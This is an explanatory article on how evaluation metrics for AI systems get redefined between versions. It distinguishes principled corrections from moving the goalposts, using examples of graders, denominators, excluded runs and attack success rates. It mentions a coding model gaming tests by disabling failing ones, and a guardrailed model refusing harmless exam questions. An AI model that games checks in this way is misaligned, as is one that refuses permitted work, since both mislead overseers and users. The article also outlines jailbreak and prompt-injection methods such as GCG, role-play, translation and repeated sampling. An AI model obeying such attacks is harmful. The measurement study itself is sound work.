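# Redefining an evaluation metric between experiment versions: principled correction and moving the goalposts

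## What an evaluation result is made of and what a new version can change

An evaluation of an AI system is a test used to judge what the system can do or how safely it behaves. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, governments run them to check developers' claims, and researchers use them to track progress. All three groups constantly revise their tests. They fix faulty questions, rewrite scoring rules, throw out runs that crashed, and change the score at which a safeguard applies.

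Some revisions to a metric make the measurement more accurate, while others turn an unwelcome result into a welcome one, which critics call moving the goalposts. The two can look identical from outside because both replace an old number with a new one under the same name. Medicine and psychology had this problem long before AI did, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from those fields.

### The parts of a result

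Suppose a model answers 500 science questions and its developer reports 76% accuracy. The developer wants to measure the model's ability to answer science questions at graduate level. This ability is the *construct*, the property the evaluation is meant to measure, and nobody can observe it directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares a benchmark (a standard, shared test) to a human ability test, with models as the test takers and questions as the test items. In a human test, an examiner treats a person's score as a sign of an underlying trait.

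The 500 questions are the *items*. The *run settings* are the conditions under which the model answered them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers settings such as the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's sampling, how much reasoning the model may do, and whether its safeguards are on. The company hosting the model also matters, because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

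The *scoring rule* then marks each answer right or wrong. A program might compare the answer with a key, or a second language model might grade it against a rubric. An *exclusion rule* determines which cases to leave out, such as questions with a wrong answer key. The remaining cases form the *denominator*, over which the evaluator computes the rate. *Aggregation* combines the scores into one figure. If the model tries each question several times, the evaluator can average the attempts or use "pass@k", which gives credit if any of k attempts succeeds. For a question that the model gets right on 30% of independent attempts, the average is 30% and pass@5 is about 83%. The two figures measure different properties of the model, and neither is the "true" accuracy.

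Scoring, denominator and aggregation together form the *metric*. One fixed combination of items, settings, scoring, exclusions and analysis is an *evaluation version*.

The 76% leads to a decision only if there is a *threshold*, the score or finding that triggers one. A company might promise extra safeguards for any model above 75%. If it later raises the threshold to 80%, the model and the metric stay the same, but the model no longer triggers the safeguards. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, points out that people use the word "benchmark" for the tasks, the scoring rule, the public comparison and sometimes the threshold, so an argument about "the benchmark" can easily be about several of these at once.

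Koyejo also distinguishes between using a score as a compass, to show which of two models is better, and as a certificate, to show that a model is good enough. Changing the test items can affect one use without affecting the other. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Claims about which model was better still held on the new version, but a claim that a model had reached a given level of accuracy might not have.

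### The estimand

In drug trial statistics, the *estimand* is the exact quantity a study is trying to determine. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), written by the council that harmonises technical rules among drug regulators, distinguishes it from two things people tend to confuse it with: the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and the estimate, which is the resulting number.

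To state an estimand, trial designers specify the treatments they are comparing, the patient population, the variable they will record for each patient, and the summary across patients (a difference in means, say). They also have to deal with what ICH calls intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. For example, a patient might stop taking the drug, add a second one, or die. ICH describes five strategies for such events, each of which corresponds to a different clinical question. A model's run that hits its time limit before producing an answer is a fair analogue of an intercurrent event, and the strategies carry over well.

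| Strategy | In a drug trial | In the 500-question test, when a run hits the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome whether or not the event happened | Restart the run and score the final answer like any other |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome had the event not happened | Estimate the score with no time limit |
| Composite variable | Build the event into the outcome, for instance as a failure | Mark the question wrong |
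| While on treatment | Use the response up to the event | Give credit for work finished before the limit |
| Principal stratum | Ask only about patients who would (or would not) have the event | Ask only about questions the model would finish in time |

Suppose two teams test the same model on 500 questions. It gets 380 right and 95 wrong, and runs out of time on 25. Team A counts the 25 as wrong and reports 380 out of 500, or 76%. Team B leaves them out and reports 380 out of 475, or 80%. Both call the figure "accuracy", but Team A has estimated how often a user gets a correct answer within the time limit, while Team B has estimated how often the model is right when it answers. Either method is valid, but it would be a mistake to list 76% for last year and 80% for this year and report a gain of four points.

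Team B's rule would also give the score without a time limit if the 25 unfinished questions were no harder than the rest, but that seems unlikely. And if Team B compares two models this way, it drops each model's own unfinished questions, so the two scores are based on different sets of questions. The US drug regulator, the FDA, warns about the same problem in clinical trials in its edition of the ICH guidance. Patients who stop taking the new drug often differ from those who stop taking the comparison drug, so an analyst who compares subsets chosen this way mixes up the effect of the drugs with differences between the patients.

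Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the estimand to machine learning by giving it four components: the scope (which cases the claim covers), the way evaluators acquire and handle the data, the metric for each case, and the aggregation. They include data handling because of a problem in Binette's earlier work, which evaluated a system that groups patent records by inventor. The evaluation used the F-score, a standard measure that combines how many of the system's matches are real with how many of the real matches it finds. Human annotators built the answer key, and to save labour they could start from the system's output and correct it. They fixed the errors that were obvious enough to notice, so the F-score compared the system's output with a partly corrected copy of that output. Binette and Reiter still consider that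 quantity useful for improving the system, but they think the evaluators should have named it as the estimand instead of only mentioning bias as a caveat.

The same score can also estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all questions like them. Team A's best estimate of both is 76%, but the uncertainty differs. If the model always gave the same answers, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 76%. Generalized accuracy treats the 500 questions as a sample, with a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500), or about 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 80%. According to *New Report*,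 NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A team that switched from one to the other could therefore gain or lose a statistically significant lead without any score changing.

### Correction, redefinition and moving the goalposts

A *correction* is a change that makes the metric a better measure of the same construct. A *redefinition* is a change in the quantity the metric measures, whether or not the change is justified. A change can be both. If Team A adopts Team B's rule and drops the unfinished questions, it redefines the metric. The change is also a correction if the construct is scientific knowledge and a faulty server caused the time-outs. But if the construct is usefulness to someone with a deadline, the new rule makes the measurement worse. The code edit is the same in both cases, so nobody can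 tell whether it is a correction without knowing what the test was meant to measure.

*Moving the goalposts* means changing the standard for a claim because of how the result came out, while presenting the claim as the same one. The accusation is easy to throw around, and it helps to split it into conditions that a critic would have to show:

1. An earlier standard existed, and it was definite enough for a result to meet or miss it.
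2. The person who changed the standard knew the result or could guess it.
3. The change favours that person's side.
4. No reason independent of the result justifies the change.
5. The person presents the claim as unchanged.

Showing that a change was late and convenient, which is where critics often stop, justifies only suspicion, because real errors also turn up late and fixing them has to help somebody. The condition that the change have independent reasons matters most and is the hardest to judge. Timing is easier to establish, particularly if the evaluators preregistered, meaning they recorded a time-stamped plan before they saw the data.

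A researcher can move the goalposts without intending to deceive anyone. She might expect 85%, see 76%, and look for what went wrong. She then finds the 25 time-outs and sincerely decides that they should never have counted. If the score had been 88%, she would not have looked, so the result caused the change even though she never thought of it that way. If the time-outs were a fair part of the test and she reports 80% as plain "accuracy", she has moved the goalposts. The FDA text similarly says that changes to the estimand during a trial can reduce the trial's credibility, whatever the motive, and should usually go into an amended protocol.

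BLEU, a metric for machine translation, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human one. The score depends on details that papers often leave out, such as how the software splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of evaluation failures by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reports that these details together can shift a score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation dataset, the gap between first and second place was 0.14 points. A developer in second place would meet all five conditions by trying a few settings after seeing the ranking, keeping the one that put its system first, and still calling the result "BLEU".

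Sceptics of AI can also move the goalposts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the AI model Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and notes that the Lean community certified it within a day. Two months earlier, *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) had restated David Hilbert's century-old definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. The Riemann proof meets that standard. A sceptic would be moving the goalposts if they accepted Hilbert's definition in September, predicted that AI would never prove a great theorem, and then insisted in December that a "real" proof was always one that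 people can understand.

It is harder to show that actual critics of the proof have moved the goalposts. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a proof to be shareable and intelligible and to give people insight, but the introduction to their article openly presents this as a new definition. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that AI companies put technical validity above accountability and understanding. That concern predates the result. As McBurnett recounts, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued in a lecture that summer for less emphasis on producing proofs and more on digesting them. The concern is an independent reason to want more than a formal proof, but not a reason to deny that the theorem is proved.

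### Gaming, late hypotheses and retired tests

Someone who moves the goalposts changes the metric and leaves the behaviour alone. People often confuse this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people start aiming at it. Under Goodhart's law, the metric stays fixed and behaviour shifts to exploit it. For example, a coding model can raise its score without improving its ability by disabling the tests that its program fails or looking up the benchmark's answers online.

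How strongly the law applies to AI benchmarks is an open question. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems published an essay that accepts the standard complaints about gaming but still credits benchmarks with driving the field's progress. Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or no overfitting on several popular test sets after as much as a decade of reuse. But that evidence comes mostly from image classification and similar tasks. Current language models train on so much of the internet that evaluators often can't tell which test questions were in a model's training data. When gaming occurs, evaluators have a good reason to change the metric, which is one way the two ideas get confused.

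Inventing a hypothesis after the results are in, which psychologists call HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), also leaves the metric unchanged. Suppose a developer notices that its new model did unusually well on the chemistry questions and writes the paper as though it had predicted a gain in chemistry. The scores are all correct, but the developer falsely implies that the prediction could have failed. Honest labelling fixes most of this problem. Under the FDA text, for example, trial reports should specify whether researchers planned each analysis in advance, added it before they knew which patients had received which treatment, or ran it after the fact.

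Evaluators also retire tests that have become too easy. Koyejo cites a 2026 study in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models. If every model scores 97%, evaluators can't use the test to rank them, so it makes sense to replace it with a harder one. The new test supports a new claim, and the old result still holds for the old test, so replacing a test that AI has passed does not by itself move the goalposts. It does when someone who had accepted the old test as proof of, say, graduate-level science ability sees the 97% and claims that the ability was only ever what the new test measures.

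## How scoring rules, denominators and exclusions change a result

An evaluator can change a result substantially without changing any test questions. Suppose a developer sends the same 500 harmful requests to two versions of a model and sorts the runs into crashes, refusals, unsafe answers and safe answers. A safe answer to a request for a phishing email might explain how to spot one.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
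|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 50 | 40 |
| Safe answers | 40 | 20 |
| Refusals | 350 | 420 |
| Failed runs | 60 | 20 |
| Unsafe share of all requests | 50/500 = 10% | 40/500 = 8% |
| Unsafe share of completed runs | 50/440 = 11.4% | 40/480 = 8.3% |
| Unsafe share of answers (completed and not refused) | 50/90 = 55.6% | 40/60 = 66.7% |

Version 2 looks safer over all requests and over completed runs, and more dangerous over answers. The arithmetic is right in every row.

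All 500 requests are the right denominator for measuring how much unsafe material the service produces in practice. But a crash then counts the same as a safe answer, which favours the developer. Version 1 crashed on 60 requests, and if an engineer repairs the server, the model will answer some of them, perhaps unsafely.

Dropping the crashed runs isolates the model's rate from its server's failures only if crashes occur at random. They may well not, because refusals are shorter than full answers, and a server that drops long connections would lose mostly answers. An evaluator can still bound the overall rate without rerunning the missing cases. If a share f of the cases is missing and the unsafe rate among the rest is r, the rate over all cases lies between (1 − f)r, if none of the missing cases would have been unsafe, and (1 − f)r + f, if all of them would. That range is 10% to 22% for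 version 1 and 8% to 12% for version 2. The ranges overlap, so version 2 could still be the worse model, though this is unlikely.

The rate among answers is the share of the model's answers that are unsafe. Version 1 answered 18% of requests, and 55.6% of those answers were unsafe, so 10% of all requests got an unsafe answer. Version 2 answered only 12% of requests, and 66.7% of those answers were unsafe, so 8% of all requests got an unsafe answer. An engineer building a filter to screen version 2's answers would want the 66.7% figure, because it is the share of the filter's input that is unsafe.

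The rate among answers is a misleading measure of the model's safety, though, because the model's refusals determine which requests count. The counts in the table would result if version 2 behaved exactly like version 1 except that it refused 30 requests that version 1 answered, 10 of them unsafely and 20 safely, and that 40 of the runs that used to crash now ended in refusals. Version 2 would then give no unsafe answer that version 1 didn't also give, but its unsafe rate among answers would still be 11 points higher. Drug comparisons can mislead in the same way when they include only the patients who kept taking their drug.

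The worst outcome is when the denominator changes between reports. A developer who published an "unsafe response rate" of 55.6% for version 1 and 8% for version 2 would appear to have cut the rate by six-sevenths. Measured over all requests both times, the rate fell by one-fifth.

### Refusals on capability tests

On a capability test, a refusal usually lowers the score, so the developer has the opposite incentive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with guardrails that refuse many questions about biology and cybersecurity, including harmless exam questions. Vals AI, an independent tester, therefore let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handle whatever Fable 5 refused (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% this way on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. With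 refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Its average on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so anyone looking only at the overall figure would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to almost 38% of the GPQA questions, which accounts for the gap between the two scores. The 93.18% fairly describes what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and the 55.56% what a customer gets without it. Neither score isolates how much science the model knows, which is what most people take GPQA to measure. Claude Mythos 5's score would be a better guide, because Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as the same underlying model without the additional guardrails.

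Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports two scores for the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallback models helping on 23 of 267 tasks, and 79.03% with those 23 counted as failures. The two scores imply that the fallback models solved 16 of the 23. Excluding the 23 tasks would give 211 out of 244, or 86.5%, the highest of the three scores.

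### Attack success rate

Safety testers often report an *attack success rate*. The attack might be a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The name suggests the share of attacks that work. But many published figures give the share of *goals* (one harmful request, say) that the attacker achieved at least once in k attempts, which is pass@k applied to attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

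1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A developer and a critic could therefore truthfully report 2% and 87% for the same system.

Real attempts are rarely independent in this sense, because some targets are easier to beat than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections beat that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. The average probably mixes scenarios where injections soon succeed with others where they almost never do. Evaluators therefore have to measure the hundred-attempt rate directly, because they can't calculate it from the one-attempt rate.

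Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its published account of how it tested the model, gives attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. On one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, so a single attempt on Sol worked more often than 15 on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have had some, which could only have lowered the rivals' rates.

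In other tests in the same document, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of a set of scenarios. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that worked and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The choice of unit can reverse a comparison:

| Model and task | Condition | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, operating a computer | With extended thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
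| | Without | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| Mythos 5, coding | Without probes | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| | With probes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, Opus 4.8 looked less secure when measured by attempts and more secure when measured by scenarios. Probes, which scan incoming text for hidden instructions, slightly lowered the share of attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5, but attacks succeeded in more scenarios. These differences are small and could easily be noise. Even so, a developer who decided whether to count attempts or scenarios after seeing this table could report either an improvement or a setback.

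The rate per attempt is the relevant measure when an attacker plants one poisoned web page and waits for thousands of agents to read it once each. The rate per scenario is more relevant when a persistent attacker can keep trying unnoticed, though Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get many tries at a target they know in advance. Reporting both also shows how concentrated the weakness is. When Opus 5 operated a computer with extended thinking, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but all the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%.

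Most developers publish less than this. VentureBeat compared documents for spring 2026 models and found that Anthropic showed how success grew with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. The quantities they estimate must be comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The paper's main example is a 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A method that varied the model's sampling settings scored 89%, while GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But the first method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the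 most promising one for judgement, whereas GCG had a single response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They drew 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported success rates of 31% for the same plain requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but the best jailbreak seems to have achieved little more than repeated sampling did.

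Chouldechova and colleagues describe raising a rate this way as "moving the proverbial goal posts by changing the aggregation". Strictly, it redefines the metric, which does not always amount to moving the goalposts.

They also found that many of the supposedly harmful requests in the denominator were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that only one clearly did. A model that answers such harmless requests gets a high attack success rate without producing anything harmful.

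Later work suggests that the problem also affects how attacks rank. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models. On one model, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception, a science-fiction role-play attack, by 32 points. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, and DeepInception only one. When both could generate up to five, DeepInception led by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the rewriting attack organised its search, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

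An attack can also have many variants, with different wordings or parameters. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the success rate for one variant is incomplete without the spread of rates across all the variants tested.

### Exact match and partial credit

Exact-match scoring gives an answer full credit or none, while partial credit rewards being close. The choice affects how sudden progress looks as well as how high the score is. Take a model that has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently. Scored by the digit, it earns p. Scored by exact match, it earns p^10:

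| Digits right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

A researcher who plots whole answers sees a model that can't do the task at all and then, a few versions later, can.

This effect was central to a 2023 dispute over "emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues had argued in 2022 that some skills are absent in smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that much of the abruptness came from the metric. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct string, scores improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. Using a larger test set, they also showed that smaller models that had appeared to score zero were above chance.

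Wei answered that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 doesn't help. That is a good reason to use exact match when deciding whether a model is ready for a job, but it doesn't justify inferring a sudden change in the model from a sudden jump in its score. The partial-credit score is more useful for forecasting the next jump.

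Sometimes an all-or-nothing scoring rule contradicts the question. Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 competition problems, and 54 of them ask for an estimate. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, which asks how many numbers up to a million have a certain property. The correct count is 130,348, and GPT-5 estimated 143,498. The problem includes a scoring formula, 25 points minus 65 times the relative error, under which GPT-5's estimate would earn 18.44 points. The benchmark's grader compared the estimate with the exact count and marked it wrong.

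### Changing the grader

Ballon and colleagues then tested the grader. They set aside 247 problems that didn't suit automatic marking, which left 4,181, and had two models mark the same answers. One was Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's creators had trained for the purpose, and the other was OpenAI's more capable GPT-5 mini.

| Model tested | Accuracy, marked by Omni-Judge | Accuracy, marked by GPT-5 mini |
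|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Under the new grader, Gemini 3 Pro rose from third place to first with the same answers. Its score increased by 6.5 points overall and by 12 points on the hardest quarter of the problems, while Kimi's score stayed the same, so no fixed adjustment could convert old scores into new ones.

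Replacing Omni-Judge looks like a correction because its grades could be checked against an independent standard. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases where the old and new graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, excluding cases where the benchmark itself was at fault. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the answer key had the same number written as 1/2 + √93/6. But the sample covered only GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5's score hardly changed. The case for the new grader is strong but indirect for Gemini, whose score changed most.

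A grader can also be equally accurate for two systems and still make them look different. Chouldechova and colleagues show why. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. Its grades give a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. A grader would produce these figures if it recognised 76% of the first system's successes and counted 16% of its failures as successes, while for the second system those rates were 90% and 30%. The grader is wrong equally often on both systems, but it mostly misses successes on the first and mostly counts failures as successes on the second.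 Evaluators therefore need to check both kinds of error separately for each system.

The most extreme case is from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A simple grader that looks for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, while a language model that judged whether the response was specific and convincing put it at 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses the researchers read, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase-matching grader and last under the language model.

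Developers also change graders. MultiChallenge tests whether a model follows instructions over a long conversation, and its standard grader is GPT-4o. In 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported results under both that grader and a newer model, o3-mini. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% when graded by GPT-4o and 46.2% when graded by o3-mini, but its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 10.5 points to 6.3. The small GPT-4.1 nano went from five points behind GPT-4o mini to more than five ahead.

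A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported only the new grader's scores. OpenAI explained that GPT-4o often mis-scored responses and that o3-mini had done better on samples its staff had inspected, but it gave no error rates. It also listed the older models' scores under the new grader, so GPT-4.1's 46.2% and GPT-5's 69.6% can be compared directly. Comparing GPT-5's score with the 38.3% in the earlier headline would overstate the gain by about eight points, because that figure came from the old grader.

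The method used to extract answers from responses can affect a score as much as a new model does. OpenAI notes that on GPQA it replaced a fixed text pattern with a language model that extracts the chosen answer. This changed GPT-4.1's score by less than one point but raised GPT-4o's from about 46% to 54%. The table in the same announcement still lists GPT-4o at 46.0% and GPT-4.1 at 66.3%, so about 8 points of the 20-point gap come from the older extraction method.

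### Tasks that won't run and runs that fail

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI reported a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1 after leaving out 23 problems that would not run on its computers, and said the score would be 52.1% if those were counted as failures. It left out the same 23 problems for GPT-5 and reported 74.9%. Counting them as failures would have lowered that score to about 71.5%, which OpenAI did not mention in the announcement. Counting them all as solved would have raised it to 76.1%.

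Leaving out the same problems for every model does little harm to a comparison between those models. Comparisons across companies are less reliable because companies may leave out different problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the test, Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI uses 484, leaving out 16. Epoch AI calculates that excluding those 16 problems could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model solved every other problem and none of the 16. The likely effect is far smaller, since at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them, and for GPT-5 mini the difference was 0.1 points. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark because of flaws in its problems, which is a different issue from problems failing to run.

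Those exclusions were the same for every model. Crashes are harder to deal with because they affect different problems for each model. The documentation for FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, records several rules for handling them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that when connection errors interrupted Gemini 3 Pro, testers retried each affected problem at least ten times before marking it wrong. For Grok 4 on the hardest tier, they were short of time, so they sent failed runs straight to scoring, which generally marked them wrong. For DeepSeek-V3.2, whose hosting service failed often, they drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried until every one finished. In ordinary runs they allowed up to 1% of problems to go unscored, and they raised that limit to 2% in November 2025.

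The scores can be recomputed from the published counts, but only approximately, because the number of correct answers below is inferred from rounded percentages.

| Model and problem set | Reported score | Failed runs marked wrong | Score without the failed runs | Score if all had been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 290 problems | 38% | 10 | 39.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 48 hardest | 19% | 3 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
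| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 290 problems | 10% | 21 | 10.8% | 17.2% |
| Grok 4, 48 hardest | 2% | 8 | 2.5% | 18.8% |

For Gemini 3 Pro on the larger set, the choice of rule hardly matters, because leaving out the ten failures adds only 1.4 points to a score with a standard error of 3 points. Grok 4's reported score, by contrast, is much less certain than "2% ± 2%" suggests. It solved one problem out of 48, but it didn't get a fair attempt at eight problems. The standard error accounts for chance in which problems are on the test, but not for missing answers.

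Sampling 100 problems for DeepSeek was the cleanest solution. The standard error is about 1.7 times what it would be with all 290, but the sample was random, so the result isn't biased towards problems that run smoothly. Leaving 2% unscored is also fairly harmless, since by the formula above it can't shift a score by more than two points. Epoch AI evidently settled some of these rules after the failures had begun, and such late decisions invite suspicion. Publishing the counts is a good defence because readers can check how much the rules mattered.

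Epoch AI treats a model that exceeds its token limit differently from one that loses its connection. The prompt warns the model that it will get no points if it exceeds a fixed number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) without submitting an answer. A zero seems fair in that case because the model can manage its own token budget, whereas a broken connection is unrelated to mathematical ability.

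Clinical researchers have to decide how to count patients who stop taking their medicine. The standard *intention-to-treat* rule is to analyse every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they went on to take. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial whose adherence results appeared in 1980, shows why. Among men given the drug clofibrate, about 15% of those who took it faithfully died within five years, against about 25% of those who didn't. This gap isn't evidence that the drug worked, because the placebo group had a similar one, about 15% against 28%. Men who took their pills faithfully differed from men who didn't, even when the pills were placebos.

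In AI tests, the denominator should include every problem the evaluator set out to run. Harder problems tend to need longer runs, and longer runs give the connection more time to break. Dropping crashed runs would therefore tend to remove harder problems and raise the score.

Intention-to-treat determines only who is counted, not what result to record for them. If a patient stops taking a drug, researchers can still find out whether they are alive five years later. A crashed run has no result, so marking it wrong keeps it in the denominator but invents a result. Retrying the run is closer to following up the patient, and it is far easier.

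Marking failed runs as wrong is also cautious only when a higher score makes the model look better. OpenAI called it conservative to score its 23 missing problems as zero, which is true for a company advertising a coding model. But in a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the same rule makes the model look safer each time a run crashes. The cautious choice in that case is to rerun the failures or report what the score would be if they had all succeeded.

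## Correcting an error and changing what is measured

The best reason to revise an evaluation is that part of it is wrong. If the answer key to a mathematics question is wrong, a model that works out the right answer gets no credit. A model can earn the point only by repeating the author's mistake or by having seen the key. If an evaluator keeps the question for the sake of consistency, it will continue to measure something other than mathematical ability.

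Errors like this can affect a large part of a test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) cites a review of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that found errors in 6.49% of all its questions and in 57% of the virology questions analysed. Anyone who used the virology questions to judge whether a model had enough knowledge to be dangerous would have learned very little.

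Errors in a benchmark also matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys, so that no correct answer can pass. A model that scores 10% fails the other 90%, and about one in nine of those failures comes from a wrong key, which an evaluator can tolerate. A model that scores 85% fails 15%, and two-thirds of those failures come from wrong keys.

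A frozen benchmark applies the same errors to every model, so its defenders can argue that the ranking stays fair. They are right if the errors lower every model's score by about the same amount, but not if some models were trained on the faulty answer key. Even a fair ranking doesn't show that a model is good enough.

The way an evaluator fixes an error determines whether the score still measures the same quantity. If only the answer key was wrong, the evaluator can correct it and re-mark the old answers. The estimand, the share of these questions that the model answers correctly, hasn't changed, and the score now estimates it properly. Correcting the wording of a question produces a new question, so the models have to answer it again. If the evaluator deletes the question, the score covers only the remaining questions.

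### FrontierMath

In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a grader and a question in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark. For the problem whose grader was faulty, staff re-marked the answers that models had given in earlier runs and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved it. This was a very clean correction, because staff applied the new grader to every model's old answers and gave no model a second try.

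The other problem had a faulty statement. Epoch AI re-ran the corrected version for every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. A model below the cutoff had solved at most four of the 48 private problems, so it would probably have failed this one too, and one problem is worth only 2.1 percentage points. Still, only the stronger models got a fresh attempt. If the faulty version was impossible to pass, this can only have widened the gap between them and the weaker models.

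A third error shows that scores can depend on whether the evaluator corrects a question's text or its answer key. Epoch AI had misstated one of FrontierMath's public sample problems. Several models had found the answer to the problem as printed, 281,718,171,540, but were presumably marked wrong because the key held the answer to the problem the author meant to ask. Epoch AI could have fixed this by changing the key to match the text, which would have given those models credit. It changed the text instead, so their answers no longer applied. It left the old scores alone because the public problems are only illustrations.

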